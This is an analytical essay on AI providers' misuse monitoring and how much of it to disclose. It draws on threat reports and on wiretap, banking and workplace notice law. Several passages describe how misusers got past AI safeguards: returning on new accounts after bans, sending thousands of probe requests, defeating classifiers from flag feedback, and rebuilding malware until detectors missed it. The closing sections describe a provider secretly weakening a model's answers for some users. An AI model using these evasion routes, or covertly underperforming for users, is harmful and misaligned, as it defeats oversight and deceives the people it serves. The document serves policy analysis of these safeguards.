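Cofone and Strandburg go further and argue that decision makers exaggerate the threat. On their account, disclosure leads to harmful gaming only under certain conditions:

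- the proxy is only loosely connected to what the decision maker cares about;
- people can change the features that the algorithm uses;
- they understand how the algorithm combines those features well enough to know what to change;
- the change costs them less than they gain from a better decision.

Lie detectors are open to gaming because nerves can produce the same physical signs as lying and people can learn to control those signs. A mortgage lender's use of income and savings is mostly not, because these are closely tied to the ability to repay and difficult to fake. Canadian banks therefore publish what they consider without causing much gaming. Cofone and Strandburg recommend that decision makers usually disclose what an algorithm is trying to predict, and often the features it uses, but not the weight it gives to each.

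They also warn that an organisation may talk up the danger of gaming to avoid scrutiny, because secrecy can hide bias or careless design. Often it could invest in a better proxy instead of keeping the current one secret. AI providers face the same temptation, because a classifier that over-flags one group's slang will embarrass them only if somebody finds out.

Cofone and Strandburg's reassurance applies less well to chatbots than to loans. They treat false information as a minor problem because a lender can check an applicant's income with a third party, but most of what a chatbot provider knows about a user's purpose is what the user typed. The novelist from the courthouse example can say her question is for a novel, but so can someone who isn't writing one. Cofone and Strandburg also expect complicated formulas to defeat most attempts to game them. But people can apply for a mortgage only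 occasionally, while a chatbot user can try again in seconds and doesn't need to understand the formula if he can see the result.

Providers can decide what to keep secret by considering how easily misusers could change each signal and how closely it is tied to the misuse. The features of a single message are usually the easiest to change, so a list of them would help misusers most. Signals from an account's behaviour over time are harder to fake without giving up some of the misuse. The harmful content itself is the signal most closely tied to misuse. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon has to obtain them in some form, so telling him that the provider checks for them doesn't help him much.

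### A small model of deterrence

Disclosure can change both how likely misusers think the provider is to catch them and how likely the provider actually is to catch them.

Suppose a misuser gains *b* if he escapes detection, loses *c* if the provider catches him, and believes his chance of being caught is *q*. His expected gain from an attempt is (1 − *q*)*b* − *qc*, which is positive only when *q* is below his cut-off, *b*/(*b* + *c*).

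Suppose a man's account is in his own name and holds years of work, so that he would gain 1 from undetected misuse but lose 4 if he were caught and banned. Misuse is worth trying for him only if the chance of being caught is below 20 per cent. He thinks nobody is watching, so he is ready to try. The provider then announces its monitoring, he correctly concludes that it catches 30 per cent of attempts, and he gives up. If the provider goes on to publish its exact signals, and this cuts detection to 15 per cent, he again has a reason to try.

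A professional with throwaway accounts may lose only a tenth as much from a ban as he gains from a success. He would then break even with about 91 per cent of his attempts detected, or ten lost accounts for every success, so truthfully announcing a 30 per cent detection rate will not deter him. The provider can stop him only by detecting the misuse or by making each ban a bigger loss. At 30 per cent detection, a ban would have to lose him more than 2.3 times what he gains from a success. This is a reason to link accounts and to tell users that a ban can extend to all their accounts.

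A larger example shows where secrecy makes a difference. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse the service, 600 with accounts they value and 400 with throwaway accounts, and the provider catches 30 per cent of attempts.

- If the provider says nothing and everybody thinks detection is rare, all 1,000 try and 700 succeed.
- If it announces the monitoring, the 600 give up. The other 400 try, and 280 succeed.
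- If it also publishes its signals and detection falls to 15 per cent, all 1,000 try and 850 succeed.

Now suppose the 400 professionals have already worked out the signals, so the provider catches only 15 per cent of them whatever it publishes. After the announcement alone, 340 of them succeed. Publishing the signals still raises the total number of successes to 850, and all 510 extra successes come from the people with accounts they value. So even if professionals learn everything by trying, keeping the signals secret can still be worthwhile because it deters amateurs.

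All these figures are invented, and Cofone and Strandburg would tell a provider to prove the fall from 30 to 15 per cent. The calculation also assumes that people weigh costs and benefits, which many don't. Somebody who badly wants to hurt others may value success at 100 instead of 1. That puts his cut-off above 0.96 even if he has a lot to lose, so only actual detection matters for him, as it does for the professional.

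The seven kinds of disclosure affect the two types of misuser differently:

| What the provider discloses | Misuser with an account he values | Misuser with throwaway accounts |
|---|---|---|
| That monitoring takes place | Gives up if he now thinks detection is likely enough | Carries on |
| The rules | Learns what the provider forbids, which may be all he needed to know | Learns which requests to disguise |
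| Kinds of method | May think detection more likely and a ban more costly | May change his habits, at some expense |
| Who reads chats, and how long the provider keeps them | Learns that old conversations can still count against him | May look for a service that stores less |
| Exact thresholds and signals | Tries if detection falls below his cut-off | Succeeds more often |
| What happened to this user | Learns that detection is real, usually after losing something | Learns a little from each ban, cheaply |
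| Totals | May raise his estimate of detection | Learns almost nothing |

Under this model, announcing that monitoring exists can therefore only help, provided the announcement makes misusers think they are more likely to be detected. That fits the hacking experiment described earlier, in which a warning shortened break-ins but didn't reduce their number, since intruders on somebody else's computer have little to lose from being thrown out.

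Publishing storage rules can show misusers where detection is weakest. Anthropic describes a platform that gave researchers in unsupported regions covert access to Claude and used a zero data retention (ZDR) service to hide content. Providers can't keep ZDR secret, because it is a selling point for honest businesses. They have to make up for the lost visibility in other ways, such as the newer systems that search archives held by customers.

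Publishing totals is safer. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year. That figure may deter a few inexperienced misusers, but nobody can work out the chance of detection from it without knowing how many misusers Anthropic missed. Anthropic also splits its reports of child abuse material by detection method, with 12,614 from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new images. Readers learn that both methods work, but not how to avoid them.

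Under this model, providers also have a motive to exaggerate how much misuse they catch. A provider that catches 30 per cent will deter more amateurs if it can persuade them that it catches 90. Professionals will discover the real rate by trying to misuse the service, so honest users are the most likely to keep believing the exaggeration.

### How banned actors have reacted

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. These reports are probably the best public evidence of how misusers adapt. In many of the cases they describe, a ban or refusal didn't end the activity.

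In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research aimed to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a covert access platform that served dozens of life scientists. The company banned the associated accounts and informed other AI companies and governments. The operator was back within days. Within weeks he was using new accounts under new identities, and he changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models.

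Larger organisations can prepare for bans. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a huge scale and train its own models on them. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. It also says an unnamed AI lab sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out which would get past Anthropic's protections. Most failed, but the lab used what it learned from the rest in a larger campaign.

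OpenAI has seen similar behaviour. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) mentions banned actors who had apparently used, or tried to use, another US lab's models too. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) reports "recidivism" by a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for other companies' video models. The main case in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concerns a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused his request to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but status reports he later asked it to edit suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

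In all these cases the actors were responding to refusals and bans, or had other models available. A provider can't hide a ban from the person it bans, so secrecy about thresholds would have made little difference. The cases support the claim that determined misusers adapt, but they are weak evidence that misusers learn how from published information.

Some misusers seem to pay no attention to what providers publish. OpenAI had been issuing threat reports for two years when it described how scam workers in Cambodia had used ChatGPT. A few had asked it for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". A Chinese user gave OpenAI much of its evidence by having ChatGPT polish internal reports on secret operations. He could have learned from OpenAI's earlier reports that investigators read this kind of material.

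Some people who misuse AI services carelessly type confessions into their chats. This is a reason not to make notice of monitoring very prominent, although providers rarely make this argument. If every chat opened with a reminder that staff may read it, some of these people would presumably stop confessing, and providers would lose evidence. Some would also stop misusing the service, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

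The reports can't settle that question because they cover only people whom the providers caught. They leave out anyone who read a notice and gave up, or who read it and avoided detection. The cases aren't typical of those caught either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones, and its *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts banned for malicious hacking, which are only a subset of its bans. The company also draws conclusions that support its own policies. It argues from the biology cases that safe access requires some data retention, which it had already made a condition of using its most capable models.

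### What the threat reports give away

The reports themselves disclose surprisingly detailed information in places. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI says it inferred that one group of users was in mainland China partly from their working hours and the type of Chinese characters they used. Anthropic lists web domains, a network address and the names of apps connected to a dating scam in which more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. It also says it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It describes in general terms some kinds of research that its biology classifier lets through by design.

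Both companies evidently think the benefits outweigh the risks. In its June 2025 report, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI says it shares its findings to strengthen defences across the internet. Other companies can search their own systems for the same domains, and governments can see how threats are changing.

The providers reduce the risk by publishing only after they have shut an operation down, when the actors already know they have been detected. They also withhold some details. In the biology cases, Anthropic names some of the viruses but not the institutions or countries, partly because the scientists may not have intended any harm. It gave Apple and Google the app store identities of the dating apps' publishers but didn't publish them.

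A provider that has to regularly replace the signals it uses to spot misuse gives away less by describing last year's signals than by describing today's. Signals for detecting malware can lose value quickly. One hacking group, which Anthropic connects to Russian espionage, used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware and to rebuild the malware until they couldn't. A provider's misuse signals may stay useful longer, since outsiders can't test them as easily.

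AI companies' public reports on spies and scammers give more detail about the kinds of evidence that might lead to a ban than their help articles for ordinary users do. The companies' willingness to publish these reports suggests that they could describe their evidence to users in similarly general terms without much harm.

### Who pays for secrecy?

A professional abuser can learn by trial and error what the provider detects, at little risk, because he can replace a throwaway account when he loses it. An honest user who experiments risks her only account and perhaps a year of work in it. She is also unlikely to think of testing the monitoring, and if she did, it might look like probing. Keeping the signals secret therefore leaves her ignorant of them for longer than him.

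Bambauer and Zarsky find the same imbalance in police searches on motorways. Drug rings know where the police have stopped their drivers before, and they have a strong incentive to work out the rules for choosing whom to search, because a search could mean prison. Innocent travellers risk only a short delay, so they don't bother. As the organised criminals learn to avoid searches, more of the people the police search are innocent or only petty criminals. The police could keep changing the rules, but that favours the people most dedicated to gaming them, who have the resources to keep working them out.

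If professional abusers learn how to avoid an AI provider's flags and novelists don't, novelists' conversations will make up a growing share of the flagged ones that staff read. This weakens the claim that secrecy protects the public without burdening honest users. It isn't a good argument for publishing the signals that trigger flags, though, because amateurs who mean harm would learn them too.

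The deterrence calculation applies to honest users as well. Suppose the novelist would gain only 0.1 from asking about courthouse security, because she could look it up elsewhere, and would lose 4 if the provider wrongly banned her. She will ask only if she thinks the chance of a ban is below 0.1/4.1, or one in 41. If she guesses one in 20, she won't ask, even if the true figure is one in 100,000. The provider could correct her guess by publishing how often it bans people by mistake, and a misuser couldn't tell from that figure which words to avoid.

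## How do wiretap, banking and workplace rules handle notice?

Lawmakers and judges had to decide what to tell people under surveillance long before chatbots existed. Police who tap a phone, banks that report suspicious payments and employers who read staff messages face the same problem as an AI provider, because a warning can ruin an investigation but silence leaves an innocent person unable to object. Most of these systems provide general notice that monitoring can happen, late notice or some substitute for the person concerned, and a decision by someone outside the organisation on whether the silence is justified. Banking fits this pattern worst, although banks are the closest match to AI providers.

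### Wiretaps in the United States

Congress wrote the main US wiretap rules in 1968, and anyone can look them up. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires investigators, before they listen, to persuade a judge that a particular person is probably committing a listed crime, that the tap will probably capture conversations about it, and that ordinary methods have failed or would be too dangerous. An order lasts at most 30 days, though the judge can extend it.

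The judge must have a notice served on the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order and any extensions end. The notice gives the date of the order, the period it covered and whether investigators intercepted anything. The judge may also notify other people whose conversations investigators recorded, and may let them see parts of the material. In an emergency, police can start a tap first and apply for an order within 48 hours. If the judge then refuses, the person named in the application still gets a notice. OpenAI's pages describe no such notice for a user whose chats a reviewer read and cleared.

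Prosecutors can ask the judge, without the target present, to postpone the notice for good cause, and the statute sets no maximum delay. But they can't use the recordings at a trial unless they give the defendant the order and the application for it, normally ten days beforehand. In *United States v. Chun*, one federal judge wrote that the wiretap law would be unconstitutional without its notice provision, at least for people named in an order.

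The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts also publishes yearly totals. Its *Wiretap Report 2025* counted 1,735 wiretaps that judges authorised, 24 per cent fewer than in 2024 and 58 per cent fewer than in 2015. The average tap ran for 47 days and cost about $93,000. By the end of the year, the taps had led to 5,633 arrests and 503 convictions. The longest federal tap, in a Californian drugs case, ran for 330 days. If the judge used the full 90 days allowed for notice, the target might not have learned of it until almost 14 months after it began, or later if prosecutors obtained a postponement.

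Prosecutors sent no data on 329 of the wiretaps, almost one in five, and the Administrative Office thinks some may have held back to protect continuing investigations. The steep fall is also partly due to timing, because the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared a backlog in 2024 and its total then dropped from 1,157 to 416. The courts tell readers about both problems. Judges and prosecutors report each order separately, so the courts can tell when a prosecutor's report is missing. When an AI provider publishes totals, nobody else has a second set of records to check them against.

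### Orders that stop a company telling its customer

Police who want stored emails rather than live calls can get them from the company that holds them, usually with a warrant. Prosecutors can also ask a judge to forbid the company from telling its customer about the demand. Investigators looking into the novelist from the courthouse example would probably use the same procedure to get her chats from OpenAI.

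This law has no equivalent of the 90-day rule for wiretaps. A secrecy order can last indefinitely, as members of Congress complained in a debate printed in the Congressional Record as *NDO Fairness Act of 2025* (2026). Representative Jamie Raskin said the Justice Department limits its orders to three years, but only under a voluntary policy that it can drop. Representative Scott Fitzgerald said that Google received more than 24,000 subpoenas covering nearly 54,000 accounts in the second half of 2024, and that nearly all of them came with secrecy orders. Members also had a personal interest, because a special counsel had obtained some of their phone records and secrecy orders kept them from finding out for nearly two years.

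Fitzgerald's bill, which the House passed on 31 August 2026, would limit an order to 90 days, or a year in cases of child sexual abuse. A judge could extend it by up to 90 days at a time. In most cases the judge would have to find in writing that telling the customer would probably endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to the destruction of evidence or do similar damage. When the order expired, the government would have to tell the customer what it had requested and which court had issued the order, and give her a copy of the data if she asked for one. The House has passed similar bills twice before. A Senate version, the U.S. Congress' *NDO Fairness Act of 2026* (2026), hasn't become law either.

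For now, whether customers learn of a demand depends largely on whether the company is willing to challenge the secrecy order. Prosecutors have sometimes obtained one "omnibus" secrecy order for a whole investigation and attached it to each new demand. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), a federal appeals court probably made these orders easier for companies to challenge in July 2025, even after they have lapsed. When an order lapses, the company is usually free to tell the customer but doesn't have to.

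### Twitter's missing number

The FBI can also demand subscriber and billing records, but not the content of messages, by sending a company a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval. If a senior official certifies that disclosure could harm national security, an investigation, diplomacy or somebody's safety, the company can't reveal that it received the letter.

Until 2014 the government also treated the number of such demands as secret. Congress then allowed companies to publish totals in bands. *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress and VanDyke, 2023) sets out the four options, with bands from 100 to 1,000 wide. The lowest band in each option starts at zero, so a company that chooses bands of 500 reports "0 to 499" whether it received three letters or none.

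Twitter wanted to publish the exact figures for the second half of 2013, including any zeros, or at least much narrower bands. The FBI refused and Twitter sued. Judge Daniel Bress, writing for the appeals court, accepted that the ban restricted speech because of its content, so the government had to meet the strictest constitutional test. He found that the government met it, because foreign adversaries could use exact numbers to work out which services to avoid and which to use. Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but thought the court could have reached it without reading classified evidence. The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Twitter, called the ruling a new low in judicial deference to claims of national security. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024.

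The government's argument is strongest for small numbers. Someone choosing between two email services would find it useful to know that the FBI has never sent a demand to one of them, but would learn little from knowing whether a large service received 2,100 demands or 2,400. AI providers have a smaller version of this problem, because publishing a separate total for a new product with three bans might lead misusers to it.

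Secrecy about individual letters sometimes ends. Since 2015 the FBI has had to review whether each ban on disclosure is still necessary when it closes the investigation, and also after three years. First Amendment Watch reported that Twitter published 26 letters it was free to discuss instead of reporting numbers in bands, because it considered this more meaningful.

Targets of intelligence surveillance, unlike targets of ordinary wiretaps, may never be told about it unless the government uses the results against them in court. Under the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 95-511* (1978), this is possible even for emergency surveillance that a judge later refuses to approve. If the government shows good cause, the court can postpone notice for up to 90 days. If the government then shows good cause again, the court must drop the notice requirement.

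### Britain's commissioner

The UK is much stricter with people who know about a warrant. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (2016) bans phone and internet companies, their staff, police and officials from revealing that an interception warrant exists, what it says or what they did to carry it out. Anyone who does faces up to five years in prison. The ban has no end date, but it has exceptions for disclosures to oversight bodies and lawyers, disclosures that the warrant allows, and information of a general nature. Prosecutors generally can't use intercepted calls as evidence, so a suspect doesn't learn about the warrant at trial.

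Britain instead relies on outside oversight. An interception warrant ordinarily needs approval from both a minister and a senior judge, called a judicial commissioner. Anyone who suspects interception can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal without having to prove it. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) inspects the agencies and reports every year.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records that judicial commissioners considered 3,059 targeted interception warrants and refused one. Officials may prepare their applications carefully, or the judges may approve too easily. The figures alone don't show which, although commissioners did ask for more information in 93 cases across all types of surveillance. The report's details about mistakes are more informative. MI5 found ten further covert cameras that had kept taking pictures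 after their authorisation ended, or whose authorisation it had been slow to cancel. Interception errors at the National Crime Agency rose from 18 to 47 in a year, which the commissioner called a matter of substantial concern.

The commissioner must tell a person about an agency's error if it caused them significant harm or prejudice and telling them is in the public interest. He found no such error in 2024. In 2023, IPCO investigated 11 possible cases and decided that the people affected should be told in two of them, one over the seizure of migrants' phones and one over a wrongful arrest. So a British target can expect individual notice only after a harmful error, and rarely even then.

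The commissioner sends his report to the prime minister, who can withhold parts that would damage national security. The commissioner can still criticise the agencies publicly. In July 2026 he published an investigation that found serious and systemic failures behind MI5's false evidence to the courts in a case about an agent known as X (summarised in IPCO, *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation*, 2026).

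### What telecom companies publish themselves

Telecom companies that want to tell customers about government surveillance have to work around bans like these. Vodafone published the best-known early report in June 2014, covering 29 countries. Verizon and a few others had already published figures, but mostly for one country each. Vodafone had to leave gaps where the law prohibited disclosure. In a small number of countries, the authorities had direct access to its network, so Vodafone didn't know how often they used it. Where a government already published national totals, Vodafone generally pointed readers to those and argued that governments, not operators, should do the counting.

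Deutsche Telekom, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor and others have published similar reports. In 2017, several of these companies joined the Global Network Initiative, a group that works on privacy and free expression. What they can report still depends on the country. US companies use the bands, and British companies can publish statistics on warrants only under regulations that ministers make.

Vodafone's report listed the countries where it had no figures and explained why, so customers could tell a missing number from a low one. AI providers' reports could be judged by whether they do the same, including when a provider withholds a figure for security reasons. However, telecom reports count government demands, so they reveal little about a company that searches its customers' messages on its own initiative.

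### Three judgments from Strasbourg

Since *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against 46 countries, has ruled on when people must be told about past surveillance. In that case, a group of German lawyers challenged a law that let the state monitor people without always telling them afterwards. The court accepted that notice might be impossible in some cases, because the threat might last for decades after the monitoring stopped and a notice could expose the agencies' methods or agents. But it relied on the German rule that officials had to inform the person as soon as they could without jeopardising the purpose of the surveillance. An independent commission, rather than the agency, decided when that was.

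In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights considered a system in which people were never told that their communications had been intercepted. The court called notice "inextricably linked" to whether people can obtain a remedy, since nobody can challenge an interception they don't know about. It repeated that the state should inform people once it can do so safely. The court had earlier condemned Bulgaria for having no notice requirement but accepted the same gap in Britain, because a British tribunal hears complaints from people who have had no notice, and Russia had no comparable remedy.

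The third case, *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), came after Edward Snowden revealed that British intelligence collected communications in bulk. The court reasoned that an independent body that can investigate even when people haven't been notified may protect them better than notice would. That makes sense for bulk collection, in which computers search the messages of huge numbers of people whom no investigator could identify or notify.

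The court still found that Britain had violated the right to privacy. Ministers, rather than an independent body, had approved the bulk warrants, and the applications hadn't included the categories of search terms, or "selectors", that analysts would use. Selectors tied to an identifiable person should also have needed extra internal approval. The UK Human Rights Blog's *UK's Bulk interception of communications violated Articles 8 and 10* (2021) explains that later checks on individual selectors didn't make up for these failings.

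The ruling on selectors offers a middle way between publishing a detection method and keeping it entirely secret. The court asked Britain to show the categories of its search terms to someone independent before the search began, but not to publish the terms themselves. An AI provider's classifiers do much the same job as selectors, and it could show their categories and error rates to an outside body without helping anyone avoid them.

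### Banks and the crime of telling the customer

Banks monitor their customers much as AI providers do. Software scans every account for unusual patterns, staff review some of the alerts, and the bank reports what it finds suspicious. The law requires these reports and usually forbids the bank from disclosing them.

In the UK, bank staff who know or suspect that money comes from crime must report it to the National Crime Agency. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, an employee who tells the customer about the report commits an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if this is likely to prejudice an investigation. Telling the customer stops being an offence once it is unlikely to do so, but nobody then has to tell them, and an employee can seldom be sure that an investigation is over. US law bans telling anyone involved in the transaction about the report, with no end date.

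A bank that is suspicious of a payment normally waits for the agency's consent before making it. The customer sees only that her money hasn't moved, perhaps days before she is due to buy a house. Jayesh Shah, a businessman, sued HSBC after it held up several transfers in 2006 and 2007 and wouldn't say why. He claimed the delay cost him more than $300 million. In 2010 the Court of Appeal let the case proceed and required the bank to prove that it had really been suspicious. Shah lost in 2012 because the High Court accepted the bank's evidence. Few customers could afford years of litigation to find out whether their bank's suspicion was real.

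Banks often close accounts after a suspicion and may not tell customers why. Unlike a phone-tap target who is told nothing, these customers know something has happened, but they can't correct a mistake if nobody tells them what it is. Banks also have an incentive to report too much. An employee who fails to report commits an offence, while an unnecessary report made in good faith has little consequence for the bank. The agency receives more than 800,000 reports a year.

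The offence also gives banks an excuse to stay silent when they suspect nothing. In 2023 the politician Nigel Farage learned that the private bank Coutts was closing his accounts. He used a data protection request to obtain an internal file, which discussed his political views as well as commercial reasons for the closure. A law firm that reviewed the decision for the bank's owner found that it was lawful and mainly commercial, but Farage would probably not have learned about the file without the request.

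The UK government then changed the rules for accounts opened from 28 April 2026. Payment providers must generally give 90 days' notice before closing one, up from two months, and explain the decision in enough detail for the customer to understand it. They must also tell the customer how to complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can look at a bank's evidence in confidence. Banks don't have to give an explanation that would break the law on tipping off.

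This exception can itself tip customers off. If banks normally explain closures, a customer who gets no explanation may guess that the bank has reported him, which was harder to guess when banks were vague with everybody. The new rules accept that some customers will guess this way so that the many whom banks drop for ordinary reasons can find out why. AI providers would face the same trade-off if they began to give reasons for most bans.

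### Reading an employee's messages

Two rulings from the European Court of Human Rights deal with employers. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, set up a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers. In 2007 the company recorded his messages over several days, including intimate ones to his fiancée, and then dismissed him for personal use of its computers, which he knew it had banned.

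In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the employee by eleven votes to six, although he knew that his employer banned personal use of its computers. It held that the Romanian courts should have checked whether the company had told him in advance that it might monitor him, how far the monitoring would go, and that it might read the messages themselves. They should also have checked whether the company had a good reason and could have used a less intrusive method. An employer that announces "we monitor computer use" therefore hasn't clearly warned staff that a manager may read their messages. AI providers' notices often have the same weakness when they mention automated systems prominently and human readers elsewhere.

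In *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019), by contrast, the court found no violation of supermarket employees' privacy, by fourteen votes to three. The manager had found that stock worth more than €80,000 had disappeared over five months. He told staff about the visible cameras he installed at the exits, but not about the hidden ones at the tills. After ten days he had footage of employees stealing, and the company dismissed 14 people.

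The judges emphasised the size of the losses, the short recording period and the small number of people who saw the footage. They warned that a slight suspicion wouldn't justify hidden cameras. The employees could also have complained to Spain's data protection authority about the missing notice. So an employer may skip notice for a while if it has a specific and serious suspicion, but it can't secretly watch everybody just in case.

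### What the systems have in common

| System | What everyone can find out | What the person affected learns | What limits the secrecy | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wiretap | Statute, yearly report by the courts | Notice within 90 days of the end | A judge must agree to any delay, with no fixed maximum | Judge, before and after |
| US secrecy order to a company | Statute, some company totals | Often nothing | No limit in the statute; 90 days under the House bill | Judge |
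| UK interception warrant | Act of Parliament, commissioner's report | Normally nothing, unless a serious error harms them | No time limit | Judge, commissioner and tribunal |
| UK bank report | Act of Parliament | Nothing about the report, sometimes reasons for a closure | Harm to an investigation | Courts and ombudsman, after a complaint |
| Workplace monitoring in Europe | Employer warns staff in advance | Usually learns when the employer acts | Covert monitoring needs a specific, serious suspicion | Courts and regulators, after a complaint |
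| AI provider in the US | Policies and help pages | What the provider decides to tell | The provider's judgement | Little, unless its statements mislead |

General notice is the most consistent element, since the possibility of surveillance is public in all of these systems. Governments have found that they can describe their powers in detail and still catch people. Individual notice varies far more. People wiretapped in the US are notified late, and people whose communications are intercepted in Britain are often never notified. Where people are never notified, lawmakers have usually given an independent body more power to review the case. Time limits on secrecy are the weakest element, since even the US wiretap statute allows notice to be postponed indefinitely.

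### How far does the comparison hold?

In a wiretap, government investigators choose a suspect, convince a judge and then listen to calls on someone else's network. An AI provider monitors its own service under its own rules and checks all users, including those nobody suspects. Because this monitoring is constant, the provider can't send a wiretap-style 90-day notice about it and has to rely on general notice. Individual notice can only cover later events, such as a reviewer opening a chat or the provider closing an account.

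Bulk interception is a closer parallel. *Surveillance measures* (2025), a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, explains that intrusion grows as the process moves from collection to searching to a person reading the results, and that the state has to justify each stage. Cheon and colleagues' five stages for AI conversations follow nearly the same order. Both suggest that a user has a stronger claim to notice once a person has read her words, though neither supports telling users about every automated flag.

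A provider shouldn't need a judge's permission to scan a message or ban a spammer, because it can't send users to prison and can argue that they chose the service, agreed to its terms and are writing to its own product. But it should still tell them about the monitoring. Bărbulescu's employer also owned the computers and had a contract with him, and the court still expected a clear warning. Employees depend on their employers more than most people depend on a chatbot, but users who are free to leave still need to know about the monitoring to decide whether to leave because of it.

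Providers also have less reason than police to delay notice for long, except while they are tracing linked accounts or when police have asked them to wait. Investigators who tap a phone need the suspect to keep talking. A provider that finds someone planning a poisoning normally wants him to stop, and once it has closed his account, he knows he has been caught.

Banks are similar to AI providers in scale and method, but Parliament and Congress imposed silence on banks. AI providers usually face no such ban, so they are freer to tell users, but their silence is harder to defend because no legislature has weighed the harm to innocent customers. If lawmakers required providers to report suspected violence, as some might after an attack, they would probably also consider a ban on tipping off users. The experience of bank customers is a reason to give any such ban an end date.

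The comparison is strongest when a provider goes to the police. If officers tapped the novelist's phone and heard her discuss getting a gun into a courthouse, the judge would have to notify her within 90 days of the end of the tap or approve a delay. If OpenAI sent the police the same words from her chat, the wiretap law's notice rule wouldn't apply, because the police intercepted nothing. No judge would have approved the disclosure beforehand, no court would count it in a yearly report, and the police might never contact her if they concluded that she was writing a novel. In Ohio she would depend on OpenAI to tell her, while in Europe she could ask OpenAI what it had disclosed and complain to a data protection authority if it refused to say.

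## Should users see when a safeguard acts on their request?

When a provider sends a conversation to the police, the conversation is usually over, but safeguards can also act during a conversation. They can refuse a request, pass it to a less capable model (a fallback), or weaken the answer. Users will notice a refusal, but they may not notice a fallback or a weakened answer unless the provider tells them. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it wouldn't tell users for one kind of request, but it reversed that decision within two days.

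### The safeguard Anthropic hid

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5, but with classifiers added because the model is so capable at hacking and biology. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as requests that looked like distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival. Anthropic promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs" and expected it in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions.

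Anthropic left a fourth safeguard out of the announcement and described it only on page 13 of the 319-page system card, its report on a new model's safety tests. The safeguard covered requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user".

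The blogger Jonathon Ready drew attention to the passage, and Willison (2026) quoted it at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The quotation is useful because Anthropic has since replaced the passage. Anthropic named three possible methods. It could alter the user's prompt before the model read it, use steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a particular direction), or retrain a small part of the model.

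Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The traffic figure is an average over everyone who used Fable 5. If the affected organisations sent a typical amount of traffic, about 30 per cent of their requests would have received weaker answers. They probably sent more than most, which would lower the share. A graduate student debugging her training code couldn't have worked out from these figures whether she was affected.

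### Why hide it?

Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard only when it ended the secrecy. Its reason was that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be targeted more narrowly, which let Anthropic launch quickly with few false positives.

Attackers can use visible flags to get around a safeguard, which is a sound but incomplete reason to hide them. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay otherwise critical of Anthropic, cites research in which the UK's AI Security Institute defeated Anthropic's classifiers knowing only whether each attempt was flagged. To withstand such attacks, a provider has to flag many more requests than it wants to stop, including more from innocent users.

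Secrecy can slow a misuser down. If a safeguard refuses his request, he knows immediately that it acted. If it secretly weakens the model instead, he has to work that out from the results. Suppose the full model solves some hard engineering problem 60 per cent of the time and the weakened model 40 per cent. He would need roughly 100 tries of each to tell them apart with ordinary statistical confidence. A rival lab could run that many tries more easily than the graduate student, although so many suspicious requests might expose its accounts.

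Readers of the essay disagreed about whether the secrecy would fool serious opponents. One thought that a state-backed lab would soon learn to recognise weakened answers and treat them as refusals, so that only ordinary people would stay deceived. Another doubted that someone who had never seen the model's full ability could easily tell that an answer had been weakened. The second reader may be right about the first few weeks, and the first about the longer run.

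The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the best case for Anthropic's choice, although he rejected it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he argued that Anthropic was trying to affect as few people as possible, and that judged by the answers alone, this was the most user-friendly design that met the company's requirements. He also noted that every AI company already trains its models to hold back on some subjects in ways users can't see.

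Limits that come from training apply to everyone, and published test scores reflect them. But Anthropic's hidden safeguard would have lowered quality for some people, based on a classifier's judgment of their requests, while the scores still described the model that others received.

### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the secrecy, and some objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model from competing researchers while using it itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, who thought this would widen the gap between Anthropic and everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the "secret sabotage" policy strengthened the claim that labs use safety to justify monopoly. An open refusal would have drawn much of the same criticism.

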